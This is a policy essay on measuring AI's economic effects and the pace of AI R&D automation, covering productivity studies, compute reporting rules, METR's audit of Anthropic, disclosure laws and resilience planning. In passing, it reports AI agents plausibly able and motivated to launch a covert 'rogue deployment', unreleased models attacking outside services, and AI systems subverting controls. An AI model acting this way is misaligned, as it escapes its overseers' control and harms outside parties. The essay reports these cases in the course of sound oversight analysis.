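The simplest way to measure AI use is to ask businesses. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The sample represents the whole economy, which no company's customer records can do, but a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish a firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot from a firm that has replaced its call centre. The share of firms that use AI can also differ greatly from the share of workers those firms employ. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, 10% of the firms use AI, but that one firm employs 92% of the workers.

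Anthropic and OpenAI can see what their users ask for, and both have published studies that sort conversations by type of task. These studies are far more detailed than a survey and can appear much sooner. But each company sees only its own customers and decides what to publish, and a conversation record doesn't show whether anyone used the answer. A government could combine company data with its own surveys by having companies classify tasks in the same way and then checking the totals against the survey results.

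People who use AI more do not necessarily benefit more from it. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in which less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%. AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, but only the experienced programmers had gained. An official who gave training money to the group that used AI least would have given it to the experienced programmers, who were already benefiting.

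Job data are closer to what a labour official needs, but they arrive late and rarely show why employment changed. Palagashvili proposed to the Senate linking firms' survey answers to their payroll records. This would help more than another survey of AI adoption, because officials could see whether firms that adopted AI then hired differently from similar firms that did not.

Security officials can also measure effects directly. In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults whether they had experienced cyber incidents, and found no detectable increase since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. A household poll would miss an attack on a power company, and attackers may need time to adapt. The result is still useful evidence against assuming that high scores on hacking tests quickly lead to more crime against the public.

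### Writing code and releasing software

Software is the best place to see how measured activity can diverge from useful output, because programmers' tools record nearly every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The measure of productivity was merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts.

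The company approached its target in the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little, but developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change to account for other events at the company. With strict controls for the calendar month, the estimated gain was a factor of 1.5, so some of the doubling may have had other causes.

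The rise in pull requests apparently reflected more work, not just developers finding ways to raise a number that had become a target. The added pull requests were larger than before, and more of them introduced features or fixed bugs. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the rise, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review in coverage, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company's chosen measure captured the gain but not these changes in review. Because the company also gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than an average.

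They did not measure whether the company's customers got more or better software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the process further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. The estimated effects of using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrink at almost every stage:

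| What the researchers counted | With AI, as a multiple of the level without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025 at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased at any of the four. The data can't show whether this is because many of the new apps were poor or because people had not found them yet.

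Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release, and AI has sped up these jobs much less than writing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A simple version with one stage and equal weights is:

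Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. An economist who predicted growth from lines of code would therefore greatly overestimate it. But output could rise quickly if AI took over the stages that now hold it back, so the small rise in releases doesn't prove that AI can't do much more. The firm that He and colleagues studied had already begun to automate its reviews.

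Both studies have limits. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have adopted it when they were about to be busy anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Other industries may also have different bottlenecks. The lesson for a statistical agency is to collect figures at several stages of production, especially the last ones.

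### Reporting rules and their critics

The United States nearly had a regular source of official data on training compute. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, sent a mandatory survey to companies that were developing or planning powerful models. In September it proposed to make the reports quarterly. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the thresholds as more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of that size could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 29 days.

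*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to report their current activities and their plans for the next six months, then answer detailed questions about security and the results of safety tests within 30 days. The rule never took effect. It depended on an October 2023 executive order that has since been repealed (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

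The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or the developer learning that it will. The Commission learns from these notices that a model exists, but quarterly figures on all large clusters would cover much more.

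Companies object that their computing plans are valuable secrets, and that a government database of them would attract spies. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. Its rule would have kept the reports confidential, and governments already handle tax returns and other business secrets. Publishing only totals would help protect companies' secrets, but less than usual because the industry has so few large companies. If the government published the combined compute of two companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Officials might have to keep the detailed figures confidential and publish broad totals after a delay.

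The reporting burden is a weaker objection to collecting data on compute. Companies that rent or buy billions of dollars' worth of chips already know how many they have, and under the proposal those with nothing new to report could have sent the bureau a short notice. Questions about safety tests and security would take much longer to answer. One of the proposal's demands was clearly excessive, since a company that fell below the thresholds would have had to file seven reports, over almost two years, confirming that nothing had changed. A government that wants mainly statistics could ask for less and would probably meet less resistance.

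Critics are right that fixed thresholds become outdated. The American cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, which was the size of the largest known AI data centre in September 2024, when the bureau proposed the rule. That maximum has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is already 50 times the European threshold. Both governments planned for updates, and the Commission can change its threshold without a new law.

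A government that raises its training-compute threshold to keep up with the largest models can miss smaller ones that match last year's largest because training methods have improved. Lowering the threshold would bring in many harmless models. Part of the difficulty is that the threshold measures one training run at a time, while most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. A government could require any company whose total spending on AI compute exceeds a set amount to report how much goes to final training runs, to other research and to serving customers. This rule would still miss a small company that copies a leader cheaply, so officials would have to test that company's models to find out what they can do.

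## The case for information from inside AI companies

People who favour disclosure think governments most need to know how much of an AI company's research its own AI systems now do. Chip counts and tests of public models cannot show this. If AI systems do enough of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems (AI R&D automation), each generation of models could help to build the next one sooner, and official plans could be out of date with little warning. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research "the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains". They think the companies are best placed to track it, and that outsiders relying on indirect signs would do far worse.

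A company's researchers use a model before the public can, so they are the first to notice if an experiment that took a month now takes a week. Outsiders see the effect only when the company releases a new model built with the earlier one's help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. One of its examples is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. Scores rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months, but nobody could tell from them whether research had become faster. Anthropic has an interest in how governments see this question, but its point about benchmarks is right.

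### The cost of late figures

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, an old figure is too low by a factor of 2^(age of the figure ÷ doubling time). The table uses METR's first doubling time of seven months, its latest of 3.6 months, and one of about four months from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

| Age of the figure | Too low by, at 7 months | At 4 months | At 3.6 months |
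|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |

An official who knows the doubling time can correct for the delay, but only if the doubling time hasn't changed. Someone who multiplied a year-old figure by 3.3, unaware that the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months, would still be too low by a factor of three. AI R&D automation is one of the most likely causes of such a change, so supporters of disclosure want to track it directly instead of waiting for its effects to appear in the trend. The table also suggests that companies should report quarterly, since quarterly figures would rarely be off by more than a factor of two, while annual ones could be badly misleading.

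### What companies and outsiders found in 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led, so the result depends on how those models distinguish leading from assisting. If they applied the same standard each month, the growth is better evidence than the 26%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. A few months of ratings are weak support for that forecast.

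Google DeepMind reached a different result in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

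Several weeks later the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He may have meant only that AI's help is now important, which could be true without any acceleration if other sources of progress have become harder to exploit. Frequent releases don't prove an acceleration either, because a company can deliver the same improvement in smaller steps. Officials should give more weight to the October finding, which came from measurements, than to the November interview, but they should also ask Google what had changed.

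Evidence from outside groups was also inconsistent. As of August, Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration. In November, after a study inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall uncertainty was wider than that interval, and it would not be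 surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR's tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help and at 2 times its old rate with it. METR thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

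### Why the estimates differ

The share of research that AI does, the speed of that research and the capability it produces are separate quantities. Suppose a team's work consists of 100 equal tasks, and AI takes over 26 of them and finishes them instantly. The team now needs 74% of the time it did before, so it works 1.35 times as fast. Now suppose instead that people still do all 100 tasks, and AI adds 35 experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. AI's share is again 26% (35 out of 135), which is just as compatible with Anthropic's figure, but the research may hardly have sped up.

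The amount of code written is an even weaker guide. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate the corresponding increase in each researcher's total output, and every model put it at more than twofold. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful. In the GitHub study, AI increased the number of software releases far less than the number of lines of code. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa.

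Even a real doubling of researchers' output would not double the rate of AI progress, because experiments also need computing power and AI does not create more chips. How much it would help is in dispute. Anthropic claimed that doubling overall progress would take an increase in productivity about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and notes that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times. The table shows what each view would mean for smaller gains, assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour:

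| Source of the estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Progress if labour is 2 times as fast | Progress if labour is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.26 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic, on Redwood's reading | 40 times | 1.14 times | 1.3 times |

A company can therefore report eight times as much code, twice as much output per researcher and only 14% more progress, and all three could be true. An official who hears only the first figure will be much more alarmed than one who hears only the last.

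METR and Epoch AI both measured capability, so they disagree for other reasons, one of which is that they looked at different models. Mowshowitz points out that someone using only public models could still argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to believe. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

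Epoch AI tracks the best score from any developer, so a company that starts from behind can speed up without changing that record. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A company's staff may also notice faster progress several model releases before a public index can confirm it. Suppose the best score on an index normally rises 15 points a year and that rate doubles. After three months, the score would be less than four points above the old trend. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a gap that small could easily be noise. Todd similarly says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in scores with Mythos could have been a fluke.

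Progress may have accelerated earlier even if it has not done so recently. Epoch AI found that the growth of its index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when AI companies turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. METR's baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024, so the company's recent doubling would come on top of an already high rate.

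METR's study is the best evidence so far about one company, because its staff saw unreleased models and data from several sources. But it only weakly supports a precise number, because reasonable changes to the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 and most of the tasks had clear answers. The study also can't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up by as much.

### Asking staff how much faster they are

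Asking researchers is the cheapest way to measure the speed of research, but a trial that METR ran in early 2025 is the standard evidence that their answers can be unreliable. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

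Those results describe tools that are long out of date, and METR tried to update them with a larger trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

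METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. People who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

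The same problem would be worse inside an AI company, where hardly anyone works without AI and managers would not want half the research to slow down for an experiment. Comparing a new model with an older one, as METR did in its later pilot, is more practical. A company could repeat the comparison with every new model to measure how much each release adds.

Companies still use staff surveys. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found the survey evidence weak and recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Few people would have noticed such a mistake without access to the responses.

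### Which indicators to collect

IFP proposes five categories of information, building on findings from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and from the Elasticity Institute:

- General capabilities and the science of AI, such as how models perform on long or messy tasks, and how much of their progress comes from each stage of training.
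- Capabilities that matter for AI research, from writing code to choosing experiments and managing a team.
- Each company's own automation, including trends in research staff and AI use, how often people review AI's work, how compute divides between uses, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones.
- How the company manages the risks of automation, and any incidents.
- The documents that set out how its models should behave.

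Sarma and colleagues suggest a shorter list for frequent monitoring: time horizons, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them. They also want governments to set triggers in advance, so that officials would rethink any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems could complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI had substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

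A trigger like that needs a definition of "substantially automated" before anyone sets a threshold. By Anthropic's rating method, the company was already halfway there in August. If the term means that nobody has to check the work, the company may have been far from it. A company that expects new rules to apply at 50% also has a reason to choose a definition that keeps it below that level.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and considers who could collect each one. It adds two concerns that matter to a safety official as much as speed does: whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work. It would be alarming if a company relied on AI for more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI's output, though either trend could be harmless by itself.

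The measures that are hardest to fake are those that leave records for another purpose:

| Indicator | How a company could distort it | What an outsider could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of AI's help | Choose the wording, sample or summary | Little, beyond the raw answers |
| Share of research that AI leads | Redefine "leads" | A sample of projects, rated by outsiders |
| Scores of unreleased models | Report the best of many attempts, or leave out a model | The outsider's own tests |
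| Incidents caused by AI systems | Look less carefully, and so find fewer | System logs |
| Number of research staff | Move people into other job categories or use contractors | Payroll and tax records |
| Division of compute between uses | Label research as customer service | Usage logs and cloud bills |
| Share of research spending that goes to compute and other capital | Move costs between budgets | Audited accounts |

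However, these measures are less direct. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on researchers and $6 billion on chips, then increases the chip budget to $18 billion, raising capital's share of the total from 75% to 90%. AI may have replaced researchers' work, or the company may have bought more chips for the same kind of experiments. Staff numbers are ambiguous too, since a company that expects AI to make each researcher more productive might hire more of them.

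The best single check is probably to have an outsider measure the gap between a company's internal and public models on tasks the company has not seen. This measure is hard to distort and directly shows how far behind the public evidence is. If the gap grew, figures on staff, compute and spending could help explain why. Chan and colleagues don't rely on any one measure, because each has weaknesses that others can make up for.

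### How the information could get out

IFP wants companies to publish most of this information voluntarily, which it sees as a return to earlier practice. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and Google published the relationship between training compute, data and performance in 2022. Voluntary publication requires no new law and makes the information available to everyone, including the forecasters and economists governments rely on.

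It also lets each company choose what to emphasise. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close to two Anthropic's estimate was.

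The difference mattered for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company that sets its own threshold, measures its own progress and writes its own summary has too many chances to interpret uncertain evidence in its own favor.

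Sarma and colleagues add that a company publishing alone may attract regulation and bad publicity that its quieter rivals avoid. They suggest joint commitments or an information-sharing arrangement that the government helps to organise.

Confidential reports to the government would avoid some of this. Chan and colleagues think four of their measures suit such reports: AI's use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert controls, how compute is divided, and capital's share of research spending. The government could then publish totals for the industry. Officials would get figures that companies would never give to rivals, but independent researchers could not check the officials' interpretation.

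Outside audits combine access with independence. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, which is very little for information about one of the world's leading AI developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The exercise led METR to a conclusion that no public benchmark could have revealed: AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

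Auditors who depend on an invitation have limited power. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and it says some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could produce the full evidence once, but regular access would be more useful for following a trend.

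IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies, where they could learn about major research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk. They could ask questions the day something changed instead of waiting for the next report. American bank regulators already keep examiners in the largest banks. Critics of that system worry that examiners come to share the banks' views, and the danger would be greater in AI, where a company could offer an examiner several times a government salary. Rotating staff between companies would help and would also let them compare the companies' claims.

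Whistleblower protection doesn't depend on the company's cooperation, so it is valuable when a company hides something. But it can't produce a regular series of figures. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. The letter showed officials that many insiders were worried, but IFP notes that it gave no specific justification for its claims, including that the companies were close to full automation.

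### What the laws require

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main American state laws. The laws' strictest duties fall on large developers, which New York defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; protect whistleblowers |
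| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the above, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | For models that pose systemic risk: test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep them secure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission |

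In California and New York, the frameworks must also cover models that a company uses only internally. But according to IFP, neither state requires disclosure specific to AI R&D automation, and neither law would have made OpenAI disclose the July incident in which its unreleased models attacked outside services. California protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. An engineer who noticed only that research had become three times as fast might not be protected. The European rules mainly concern models on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

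The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make some of these duties federal. Developers would have to explain in their published frameworks how they review risk assessments before using a model internally. They would also periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the reports could reach people able to question them.

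Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, is more relevant because it would require a report when an internal model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate advanced AI research. Read literally, "when unprompted" could exempt the ordinary case, in which researchers ask the model to do the work. A third bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen protection for employees who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to the public.

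None of these laws or bills would give governments regular figures on how much research AI does, how much faster research has become, or how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A risk assessment or an incident triggers the duties they impose. A company whose research had doubled in speed without an incident could therefore comply with all of these laws and bills and never report the change.

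IFP would require companies by law to publish how they manage risks and how their models should behave, but would leave data on automation voluntary. That seems too cautious, given how much the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differ. A short, mandatory confidential filing each quarter would be a much smaller demand than compulsory publication, and would prevent companies from withholding their figures just when they became alarming.

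### Secrets, burden and self-serving figures

Companies' main objection is that the data would help their rivals. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's study removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern. If a company disclosed that it had moved half of its training compute to a new method, competitors and foreign intelligence services would learn that the method worked without paying for the experiments.

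IFP replies that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the industry-wide technical figures already, and that the public interest in knowing about each company's automation outweighs the company's commercial interest in secrecy. It would still withhold details of recent breakthroughs. The first argument is more convincing for broad measures of speed than for how a company divides its compute. A sensible compromise is to publish the estimated acceleration and its error range, and give the supporting evidence only to auditors or officials. METR's study came close to this, though readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

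Officials could also avoid creating a central database, which companies fear would attract spies. They could inspect detailed records at the company and take away only the few numbers they need.

Sceptics also doubt that figures from AI companies are worth having. A company that wants investors may exaggerate what its models can do, and one that wants to avoid regulation may understate it. Because the bias can go either way, officials can't correct for it by marking every figure down. They can set the definitions before the companies collect the data, ask for raw survey responses, and compare the answers with records such as payroll and cloud bills. METR's reviews of Anthropic show the value of such checks, as they uncovered a counting error and a misleadingly reassuring summary.

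The reporting burden depends on the measure. Chan and colleagues consider figures on research staff, compute and spending relatively straightforward to collect, whereas tracking researchers' time takes more work, and randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI take much more. Companies with over $500 million in revenue can easily report the basic figures. The measures that take more work are better suited to an occasional outside study, which a government could fund.

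## The case for preparing without relying on forecasts

Better information about AI does little good if officials have no way to act on it. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared four days before the planned release of the model's weights, and a more accurate assessment would have given officials no more time. A hospital that had already fixed the weaknesses in its network would have been safer whatever the assessment found. People who hold the fifth position therefore want additional money to go to readiness (stronger defences, trained staff, spare capacity and agreed plans) before better prediction.

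They can also argue that preparation is neglected. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, and that few proposals deal with how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Even very reliable prevention eventually fails if threats keep coming. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts. Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives, since everyone benefits from a society that can absorb shocks, but the cost falls on whoever pays for standby capacity or delays a product.

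### Resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, but they want policies that would still make sense if they are wrong.

They first reject the usual way of handling uncertainty, which is to choose the option with the best expected outcome. An insurer can price car accidents by counting past ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Neither method works for AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. The calculation also depends on whether restricting access to AI would prevent more harm than it caused, which nobody knows.

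They also think compromise would fail. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligent system but would also concentrate power and leave many users exposed to the same flaws. Promoting open models would have the opposite effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that it does less damage. Most of the measures they list are "no regret" policies, which should help however AI develops. These include technical expertise in government, early warning systems, defences against known risks and protection for whistleblowers. They put open model releases in a separate group because these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They say governments should pursue this group cautiously and be ready to change course, which is hard with open models because nobody can recall released weights.

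Their objection to probabilities is strongest for unprecedented catastrophes and much weaker for next year's capabilities, where forecasters can learn from their mistakes. They partly concede this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which describes technical progress as more predictable than its social effects. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 description of AI in the years up to 2026 was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. The guide also extends the case for resilience to slower, more diffuse harms. Few people foresaw the harm that AI companions and flattering chatbots would do, while many predicted a wave of election manipulation that had not come.

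In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that such restrictions would gain a few months at most, because rivals and open models catch up quickly. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro is longer, but still short compared with the time needed to secure a power grid.

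Supporters of preparing without forecasts cite cybersecurity as their main precedent. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted these tools and had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. In biology, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI. IFP also recommends spending on both kinds of defence, but it warns that in some fields attackers may gain from AI before defenders can respond. Defenders in those fields need a head start, and how much of one depends on how fast AI advances.

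Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have done so little to build resilience because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is bad at. Restricting a company is easier, since a president can do it by order. More money alone will therefore not make governments ready. "No regret" policies also compete for the same budget, so an official who can afford either DNA screening or better hospital networks this year has to judge which threat will come first.

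### Planning with scenarios

Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for advanced AI the same way, using forecasts to build scenarios instead of picking a date and planning for it. Planners would choose plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and that governments are not adequately prepared for. They should include some uncomfortable ones, because plans for hard cases often work in easier ones too.

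Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from those whose value depends on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI will arrive soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it will arrive late. Technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination are useful in both cases.

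People with very different expectations about AI can agree on policies that would be useful however fast it advances. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor issued a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people at nearly everything. Kokotajlo and his two co-authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet all five supported independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and keeping current AI systems from controlling critical infrastructure on their own. It would be harder to agree on how much to spend on each policy, but a government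 could start on them without deciding whose forecast is right.

### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making, a method from RAND, makes this kind of planning more systematic. Analysts start with a plan, test it in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find out when it fails, and revise it. Lempert (2025), the method's best-known developer, argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that searching for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. Analysts usually agree on a best estimate of the future and then look for the best plan. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) point out in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that this can cause deadlock, as people argue about the estimate, or overconfidence, as they prepare for a future that doesn't happen.

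One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for the future that occurs. Suppose a government has three policies for dealing with a dangerous capability. The table gives each policy's total cost, including damage, in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Fast progress | Worst regret |
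|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 6 (0) | 20 (12) | 12 |
| Prepare fully now | 8 (8) | 8 (2) | 8 (0) | 8 |
| Prepare in stages | 2 (2) | 7 (1) | 11 (3) | 3 |

At each of the three speeds, preparing in stages costs more than the cheapest policy, but by no more than $3 billion. An official who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose it without having to estimate how likely each speed is.

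With the same numbers, and assuming progress can only be slow or fast, preparing in stages has the lowest expected cost for anyone who puts the chance of fast progress between 18% and 67%. Two officials who put it at 20% and 60% can therefore agree to prepare in stages while still disagreeing about how likely fast progress is. A forecast would be worth buying only if it could move one of their estimates outside that range.

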